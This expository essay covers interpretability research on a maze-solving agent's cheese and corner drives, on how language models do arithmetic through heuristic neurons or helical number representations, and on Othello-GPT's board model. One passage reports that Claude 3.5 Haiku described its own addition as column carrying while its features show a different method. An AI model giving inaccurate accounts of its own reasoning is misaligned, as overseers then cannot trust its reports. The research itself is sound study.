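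They scored the control they had over the mouse by taking the probability of each correct action on the path to the target, multiplying these together and correcting for the length of the path:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

A path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.6, the cube root of their product, 0.216. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all possible targets was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all eleven channels with a smaller value in each. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so other parts of the network also direct the mouse to the cheese. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach with any of these methods.

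Another way to steer is to add or subtract a whole pattern of activations. To compute the *cheese vector*, the team ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. In Turner's example of a layer with two activations, if they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1). Subtracting this vector at the starting square would trivially recreate the run without cheese. But the team also subtracted it at every other square, where the activations are different and a sensible result isn't guaranteed.

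In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector sharply reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it did not cause a similar increase. One explanation is that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would change little because the network already detects it. This would also explain why subtracting the vector often makes the mouse behave exactly as if the cheese were absent, and why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese lies within about two squares of its original position. In a few mazes, however, the edited network behaves differently from the original network in the same maze without cheese, so the explanation is incomplete.

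The team computed the *top-right vector* by subtracting the network's activations in a maze from its activations in an altered version, where a path leads further up towards the top-right corner. Adding the vector draws the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it would normally stop short. In this case, subtracting the vector does almost nothing. Turner writes of this failure, "I wish I knew why." He also found that doubling the strength of an edit doesn't reliably double its effect. In one maze, adding half the vector did little, adding all of it drew the mouse strongly to the corner, adding five times the vector did little more, and adding twenty times the vector made the mouse's movements disordered.

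When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went further into the corner. This is some evidence for the mechanism claim, because the two edits would be less likely to combine this well if the network mixed all its information about the cheese and the corner in a single calculation. But a planner with one goal might respond the same way if it stored the position of the cheese and the layout of the corner separately, since the edits would then change two of its inputs without affecting the planning.

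### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The same problem affects the eleven channels. One reader objected that channel 55 might encode where the cheese is. If someone edited the depot-seeking robot's estimate of the depot's position, the robot would drive to the wrong place, but its goal would be the same. Moving a mark in channel 55 may likewise change the mouse's belief without changing its desire, if it has one.

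The team replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant any part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese whenever there is some. A record of the cheese's position belongs to such a computation. They also argued that any motivation must consist of parts that are not motivations themselves, so it is no objection that one of the parts looks like a mere record. This settles how to use the word, but it also gives up the distinction the reader was asking about.

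The second reply is that the channels seem to set off slightly different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese under its own conditions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 steers the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If that is right, the network has several cheese-seeking mechanisms, whereas the robot has one planner that uses a single estimate. But the team had not yet worked out how the later layers use these channels, so the differences are only suggestive.

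A more direct test would change how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse without changing where the cheese appears to be. The top-right vector comes closest to such a test. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises this priority. But the vector comes from two mazes with different walls, so it may only give the network false information that a path to the extreme corner exists.

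A later experiment on the same network removed all the walls. The cheese then influenced the mouse's movements mainly when the mouse was nearby, although probes could detect the cheese almost perfectly from the activations of most layers. This makes it less likely that the mouse passes up distant cheese because the network fails to detect it. The drive towards the corner also depended on the mouse's position. In an empty maze without cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or a corner, and it showed no clear preference in the middle. Training never included a maze without walls, so some of this behaviour may just be due to the unfamiliar setting.

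### Would other training produce a purer cheese-seeker?

Another critic accepted the findings but doubted that they would hold for more capable agents. The critic thought the mouse's divided behaviour might come from narrow training, in which case a modest improvement would yield an agent that simply goes to the cheese. The critic suggested DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy, and would have bet at even odds that such an agent would get the cheese in more than 90% of the test mazes. In the team's first behavioural analysis, the existing network got the cheese in about 69% of the mazes used to check the predictions.

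Turner agreed that DreamerV3 would learn faster, but expected it to miss the cheese in some mazes and said that a score above 90% would somewhat surprise him. He also denied that the network was too weak for the task, since a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had mastered the training mazes too. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares, an area that covers the whole of many mazes, sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. Neither side reported running the experiment.

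Other results also show how much the training data matter. In CoinRun, where an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The maze networks needed more variety than the CoinRun agents did. The drive towards the corner thus results from a particular course of training, and more varied training weakens it. Shard theory would lead us to expect this, since it derives an agent's drives from its history of rewards, but it also means that the mouse is poor evidence about agents with more varied training.

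Turner concluded from the 5 × 5 training that a network can learn a goal that would not earn full reward on its own, contrary to the common assumption that training selects a goal that would and that chance or inductive bias only decides between several such goals. Going to the corner would not have earned this network full reward, because the cheese was usually a few squares away. The network still learned to go there, and it also learned to go to the cheese when the cheese was near. In training, the first tendency brought the mouse into the right region and the second took it the rest of the way. A bundle of heuristics would solve the task in this way, without either heuristic having to be a complete solution.

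### An agent with several targets

If each drive had its own parts of the network, an agent with more targets should have more specialised channels. A follow-up project tested this on Heist, a related maze game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, until it almost never failed.

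They then removed the locks and put each object in a separate arm of a cross-shaped maze, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. It still took the blue key first in 93% of runs. But the researchers found no separate sets of channels for the blue key and the green key in the later convolutional layers. The same channels responded to all four objects. As the agent approached an object, their activations changed in nearly the same way whichever object it was, but at different levels. In one layer, the average correlation between the activation curves for different objects was 0.956. In the first layer, some single channels could identify the blue key, the red key or the gem, but the next layers merged their signals.

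Since the level of activation differed between targets, the researchers tried shifting it by adding the same number to every activation in one layer. With +4.8, the agent went to the green key first in 94% of runs, and with −5.8 it chose the red key in 52%. This is probably because strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent has yet to visit, and these fade towards zero as it collects each object. A positive shift would then make the start of the game resemble a later stage. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the fourth, although the other paths remained open.

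The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to check whether the mixed activations contained a separate channel for each target. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The new features also responded to several objects each.

This limits what one can conclude from the eleven cheese channels. An agent can switch between targets without having a separate mechanism for each, so the switching alone doesn't show that the maze agent has separate mechanisms. But the keys in Heist are stages of a single task and always come in the same order, which suits one shared mechanism that tracks progress. The cheese and the corner were not stages of a task, and only the test mazes made the agent choose between them. The Heist results also come mostly from one network at one point in its training,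 and the larger shifts push its activations outside their normal range, where they may not work as they do in ordinary play.

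## How language models do arithmetic

The tests on the maze agent could not fully settle whether its two drives came from separate parts of the network. Questions like this are easier to study in arithmetic, because every problem has one right answer and researchers can run a model on every pair of numbers in a range. They can also compare the model's method with a familiar general algorithm, column addition.

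A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models in this section are transformers, which keep a long list of activations at each token's position and update it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single activation and adds its own fixed pattern to the list, scaled by that activation.

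### From 226 − 68 to 158

Nikankin and colleagues use "226 − 68 =" as their running example with Llama3-8B. The model has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the prompt takes four tokens and the answer takes one. The model must therefore produce 158 in one pass, without writing intermediate steps.

Neurons in the first layer add information about each number at its own position. One neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy this information to the last position, the equals sign. Three heads matter for all four arithmetic operations. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. Probes can extract the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards, so the neurons in the later layers must produce it.

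One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. The logit lens, applied to the neuron's fixed pattern, shows that it raises the scores of number tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as 226 being even. These often supply information to later neurons rather than directly raising the scores of the right answers. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the heuristics into types. Some neurons respond to a range, some to a remainder (such as 2 when a number is divided by 5) and some to a pattern of digits (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units). Others respond to two identical operands, and in subtraction these neurons raise the score of the answer 0. In division, some neurons raise the scores of a few unrelated results.

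The neurons' direct contributions to the score of a possible answer r add up:

s(r) = h₁w₁(r) + h₂w₂(r) + … + hₙwₙ(r)

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the problem, and wᵢ(r) is how strongly that neuron's fixed pattern favours r. In the invented example below, each of four rules adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
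| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **3** |

Each rule fits many numbers, but 158 is the only whole number that fits all four. Its lead is small, though. If these five were the only possible answers, softmax would give 158 a probability of about 40%. If each rule added 3 instead of 1, the probability would be about 83%. So the probability depends on how much each rule adds as well as which rules apply.

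### Removing the heuristics

The circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.96 contained whole blocks of neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their averages, faithfulness remained high. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the problems a given rule applies to with an equal number of problems on which the neuron contributes most. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as an instance of the rule. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons fit at least one named heuristic. The standard is fairly lenient, because a neuron can miss up to 40% of the problems its rule covers, and the researchers tested each neuron against many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

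Ablation gives stronger evidence that the model uses these heuristics. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In the invented example, removing the rule about even results would leave 158 tied with 153. The real model's rules overlap more, so the remaining heuristics often still produce the right answer. Removing neurons also does less damage because some of them don't respond to all the problems their rule should cover.

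In a further test, the researchers identified the heuristics that apply to each problem and switched off the best-matching neurons from all of them at once. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics do not apply.

Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right when both numbers are at most 300, but only 84% of multiplications. To find out why it fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so missing heuristics were not the cause. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems, but a hundred problems is a small sample.

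They also examined how the heuristics developed in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies (checkpoints) from many stages of training. The earliest checkpoint they studied, from step 23,000 of 143,000, was the first to do relatively well at arithmetic. From then on, the finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed to performance. Switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The heuristics were thus the main mechanism from the first checkpoint studied, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier one. Even the finished model solved only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions. It solved 75% of divisions, largely because half of the division problems have the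 answer 0.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark reach a different conclusion about some of the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. With these smaller numbers and with instructions in the prompt, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent a single number. In GPT-J, some of the activations rise steadily with the number, while others repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A point that rises steadily while going round a circle traces a helix. They use the word for the whole combination of one straight line and four circles, one for each period.

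Adding numbers on a circle works like turning the hand of a clock. On a clock face with T marks, the number a lies at the angle θₐ = 2πa/T, and the network can store this position as two coordinates, cos θₐ and sin θₐ. With ten marks, 6, 36 and 96 all share one position. Adding b means turning the hand further by the angle of b, and the angle-addition identities give the new coordinates:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

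sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

Since θₐ + θ_b = 2π(a + b)/T, these are the coordinates of a + b. The same few multiplications work for every pair of numbers. Researchers first described this method, called the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained only on addition with remainders.

Take 36 + 59 on the face with ten marks. The number 36 lies at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 59 lies at 324°, with coordinates (0.809, −0.588). The identities give

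cos = (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1

sin = (−0.588)(0.809) + (−0.809)(−0.588) = 0

The point (−1, 0) is halfway round the face, at 5, so the sum ends in 5.

One way to get an answer from these positions is to compare them with the position of each candidate answer c. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products gives cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), which is 1 when c has the right remainder and less than 1 otherwise. The table shows these scores for 36 + 59.

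| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The largest circle barely separates 95 from 94 (its exact score for 94 is 0.998), so a little noise could confuse them. The smaller circles separate those two clearly but don't separate 95 from 85. No circle separates 95 from 195, so the network would need the straight line for that.

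### Evidence for the Clock algorithm

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. At the best layer, the real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and an approximation built only from the helix's nine components raised it by 7.21. Principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, raised it by 6.13 with the same number of components, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's result is not merely due to having nine components to adjust.

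In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to complete 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with values from a formula based on the helix preserved about three quarters of that performance.

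Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, so the evidence covers the positions before and after the turn but not how the models make the turn. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock algorithm might be one of several methods that work together. The helix also did worse than principal component analysis when GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, divide one by 5 or solve a simple equation.

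### Two paths through 36 + 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 and published their account in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then mapped which features influence which others on this problem.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" feed into a feature for "a sum near 92". Another path determines the last digit: "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed into "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The full account divides the first path further into a rough estimate and a more precise one.)

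The researchers tested the paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the path for the last digit.

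Simple arithmetic explains why the model needs features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9. Consider a unit that adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is above zero. For any such unit, with f as the total,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A unit that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. Recognizing every sum of 5 takes at least one intermediate step, and features that cover particular pairs can provide it.

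In a companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers asked the model how it had got 95. Its response described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the features that produced 95 were the same as before, with the same two parallel paths. According to the researchers, the model learns to describe methods by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

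### Whether the accounts conflict

The accounts agree on much of the mechanism. Attention heads bring information about both numbers to the last position, where MLPs make many partial contributions that add up to the answer. Several of the heuristics also correspond to positions on circles. For example, "the result is even" is a position on the circle with two marks, and "the result ends in 5" is a position on the circle with ten. A range such as 150 to 180 corresponds less closely, but the straight line and the largest circle both carry information about size.

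The Anthropic researchers found some important features that the circles can't describe, such as those for numbers that begin with 95. They still regard their findings as compatible with the Clock algorithm and describe their two paths as high- and low-precision versions of it. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the circular features found in earlier work are only one part of a more complicated mechanism.

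*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 and converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle, which it could turn by six places instead. Patching activations for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Patching in the other direction, from questions about months into ordinary sums, produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", patching often showed that it had computed the right sum.

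Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. They form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle of a different period. In the example of 6 + 8 from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, one cluster computes the sum's remainder when divided by 2, which is 0, another computes its remainder when divided by 5, which is 4, and so on. A single neuron could look like a heuristic for a remainder, even though its cluster carries out one step of a more general method.

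If this is right, the two accounts describe one mechanism at different levels, at least for addition in this model. The remaining question is whether that mechanism works for every pair of numbers. The Clock algorithm, if carried out exactly, always gives the right remainder, and with the straight line it would count as a general algorithm for sums of this size. A bundle of separately learned rules could be right for numbers ending in 6 and 9 but wrong for 7 and 9. The models' mistakes, which Nikankin and colleagues contrast with a real algorithm, are not enough to distinguish the two, because a noisy version of the Clock algorithm would also make mistakes. Neurons that fail to respond where their rule applies are better evidence for a bundle, unless other neurons in the same cluster make up for the gaps. Researchers could check this by measuring whether each cluster produces the right remainder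 by itself for every pair of numbers.

The evidence from steering is also incomplete. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, which suggests that all these tasks share the same circles. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and Goodfire concedes that this leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete." The bundle-of-heuristics explanation has more support for multiplication and division, because the helix predicts GPT-J's behaviour less well there.

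### Symbols, words and code

A rule that responds to a pattern in the numbers might work only when the problem is written in a particular format. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of a set of multiplication problems written in symbols, 96.9% of the same problems written as Python code and 65.3% of them written as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format or the same neurons in a different state.

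The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, while other neurons are more specific to one format. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages quickly degraded arithmetic, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. In addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all its performance when only the other neurons in the later layers were replaced with their averages. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the model may still use different parts to interpret word problems and code.

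Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come mostly from the state of shared neurons, not from separate circuits. The result does show that the neurons carry answers in a form that works across formats. But activations from a successful run may already contain the right answer, so copying them could repair a failure that began much earlier, for instance in reading the word problem.

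The evidence that each neuron keeps the same role is more mixed. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons received the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, with the highest share for addition (53.9%) and the lowest for multiplication (20.1%). Neurons can have several labels, and partial agreement was much higher. Between two formats, 75% of the labels a neuron had in either format were common to both.

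Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses its addition features in unexpected places. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of costs. It is also active in academic citations when the model predicts the year of a journal's volume 36, if the year before the journal was founded ends in 9. Replacing this feature with the one for two 9s changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. A rule can thus be narrow, covering only one pair of digits, and still apply in many contexts, even without a plus sign.

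### Short sums in a single step

All these experiments use small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300, and the studies of the helix and of 36 + 59 used numbers below 100. Llama and GPT-J receive each such number, 226 for example, as a single token, which makes column addition hard to apply because it works digit by digit. Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, receives each digit as a separate token, so it may add by a different method. The findings also concern answers that the model gives at once. A model that writes out its working can break a long sum into short ones, and it could then follow column addition while using heuristics for each step.

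People identified the heuristic types by looking at patterns of activation and naming the ones they recognised, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias. The 9% of important neurons that match none of the types may follow rules that people haven't thought of. The neurons that do match may be simpler to describe together than one by one, as those in layer 18 appear to be.

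## A network that tracks the Othello board with many local rules

The heuristics in arithmetic produce an answer directly. To find the legal moves in Othello from a list of earlier moves, a network must first work out the current board position. Researchers can therefore use Othello, unlike arithmetic, to test whether a network can hold an accurate model of its world and still compute that model with a bundle of heuristics.

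In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a line of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then flip to the other colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and about 25 million weights. It receives each game as a list of tokens, one per move. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a network on data that excluded all games starting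 with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorized sequences cannot explain the performance.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Two-layer probes misclassified 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20% error.

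*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes reach 99.6% accuracy when the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white. A black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours" each turn, so a probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every time, which a weighted sum cannot do.

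To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have learned the right moves from examples. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors with a simpler edit, which added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

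The network's internal representation of the board does not fully explain its move predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had all the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the network sometimes had the moves first, and this became more common as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough to predict the moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late games, which suggests that the network uses more than one method at that stage.

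### One rule on two positions

These experiments left open how the network gets from the moves to the board. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed that it combines many independent rules, each confined to a small area. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of them in detail. Rows have letters and columns have numbers, so B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below A4. The rule is:

*If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

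"Theirs" means the colour of the player who has just moved, and "mine" means the colour of the player who moves next. The table shows column 4 in two invented positions, before and after a move to A4.

| Square | Position 1, before | Position 1, after | Position 2, before | Position 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | empty | theirs | empty | theirs |
| B4 | mine | theirs | mine | mine |
| C4 | mine | theirs | mine | mine |
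| D4 | theirs | theirs | mine | mine |
| E4 | theirs | theirs | mine | mine |
| F4 | empty | empty | empty | empty |

In position 1, the discs on A4 and D4 enclose B4 and C4, which flip, so the rule is right about all three squares. In position 2, the move is legal because it encloses a disc along row A. No disc at the bottom of the column completes a line, so nothing in the column flips, and the rule is wrong about all three squares.

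A single neuron in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) carries out this rule. In a sample of 50 games, it was active when a player took A4 except in six games, exactly those in which B4 or C4 was still empty. In seven other games, the neuron was active even though B4 or C4 was "mine" after the move, as in position 2. In six of those seven, the network's representation of the affected squares did not settle on the right colour until layer 3 or 4.

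The rule checks whether B4 and C4 have discs on them but ignores their colours. Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves shows directly which squares are full, while the colours depend on every flip so far. Three attention heads in the first layer carry a signal forward if B4 appears earlier in the list. Without that signal, another neuron becomes active and suppresses the rule. The case study does not trace the check on C4.

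In the game that led to its discovery, this neuron's rule accounted for only 20 to 25% of the change in how the network represented C4 between the first two layers. Two other neurons, which also shift several squares below A4 towards "theirs", contributed to the same change.

### How many neurons follow rules

Lin and colleagues also examined how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs with an empty square at one end and the player's own disc at the other. The researchers looked for neurons that respond only to patterns for one particular move. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines how rarely a neuron misses its patterns and how rarely it is active without them.)

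Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average and barely affected other moves. In a position with ten legal moves, each should get about 10%, so the loss is noticeable but partial. Ablating the pattern neurons in the last layer raised the matching move's probability by 15 points, which suggests that they reduce the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too much. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because nobody can take a corner in the first few moves.

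Lin and colleagues called their report interim. Their best guess was that the network has only a bundle of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single succinct algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees kept the network's predictions accurate, while replacing them with their average activations sharply reduced accuracy.

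Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern for a move, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees predict, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must support it too. These may include groups of neurons, or rules with more than four conditions, which the trees would miss.

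### Whether the rules amount to an algorithm

One objection is that Othello-GPT may have no way to compute the board that takes less computation. A programmer would update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. The network has only eight layers, and it cannot continue from its own finished board, because the early layers at move 21 have no access to what the later layers produced at move 20. It has to work with unfinished results, so it is reasonable for it to make rough guesses that later layers correct. If this is right, the rules are better evidence of the limits of the network's design than of any tendency of training to favor heuristics. One reader of the 2024 report suggested testing this by training a transformer on pictures of the board, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from the moves. If that network also learned a bundle of rules, the number of steps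 needed to track the board could not be the reason.

Another reader questioned the distinction between a bundle of heuristics and an algorithm. A program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops performs many local checks when it runs. If a parallel machine did them all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the rules count as an algorithm if a short program could generate them all.

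This argument is persuasive for the step from the board to the legal moves. For each square and each of the eight directions, the enclosed line can contain one to six discs, depending on the distance to the edge of the board. This gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, or 1,036 in total. A short loop of code generates exactly the patterns that the neurons detect, although the neurons don't cover all of them equally well.

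The argument is weaker for the step from the moves to the board. No correct program would contain the rule for A4, because the rule gives wrong results whenever the column is full but nothing in it flips. A short program could still generate a similar rough guess for every square and direction, and later layers could correct the mistakes. We would need to find matching neurons all over the board to support this.

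In a bachelor's thesis project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) looked for neurons of this kind. Each of Maar's rules specified a square, a direction and a number of discs to flip. Within a layer, most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had a great many. Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied in a given position, replaced the others with their average activations, and checked whether the network still flipped the right discs. In most layers, the network did no better than when every neuron was replaced with its average.

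Maar calls this mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons implement interpretable rules, and notes that the experiment covered only one narrow set of rules and might contain a programming error. The criterion for matching a neuron to a rule was also loose. The result is compatible with that of Singh and colleagues, who replaced only the neurons their trees predicted well and left the rest intact. Together, the two experiments suggest that the rule-like neurons matter but are not sufficient on their own.

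Maar also found a mechanism that looks less like a set of local rules. Many attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This works like a weighted average and can correct mistakes in the network's latest version of the board. A simplified model of this process matched the real attention layers on the colour of 81.8% of discs.

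### One board from many rules

The rules all contribute to one representation of the board. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes many early circuits that together compute a single world model and many late circuits that each use it. Singh and colleagues tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board by erasing the directions their 99.4% accurate probes used, then training new probes on what remained. The new probes did no better than chance, so any second copy would have to be in a form that linear probes cannot read.

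A network can therefore have a world model and compute it with a bundle of heuristics. A theorem that capable agents must contain world models would not show that they lack heuristics, because it would not establish how they compute those models.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello experiments to seven language models and argues that such models learn the structure and rules of the game "rather than merely memorizing patterns". Lin and colleagues do not propose memorization either, although their reading seems opposed to this one. The rule for A4 is not a memorized pattern in this sense, since it applies in games that the network has never seen. Success on new games is therefore evidence against memorization but not against such rules.

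The study also sets a stricter standard, under which a world model should ideally be a homomorphism, meaning a mapping that preserves the structure of what it represents. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position should then be interchangeable from that point on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into tests that don't require access to a model's activations.

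They first showed that correct predictions don't prove that a network tracks the board. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, but its next move is legal over 99% of the time.

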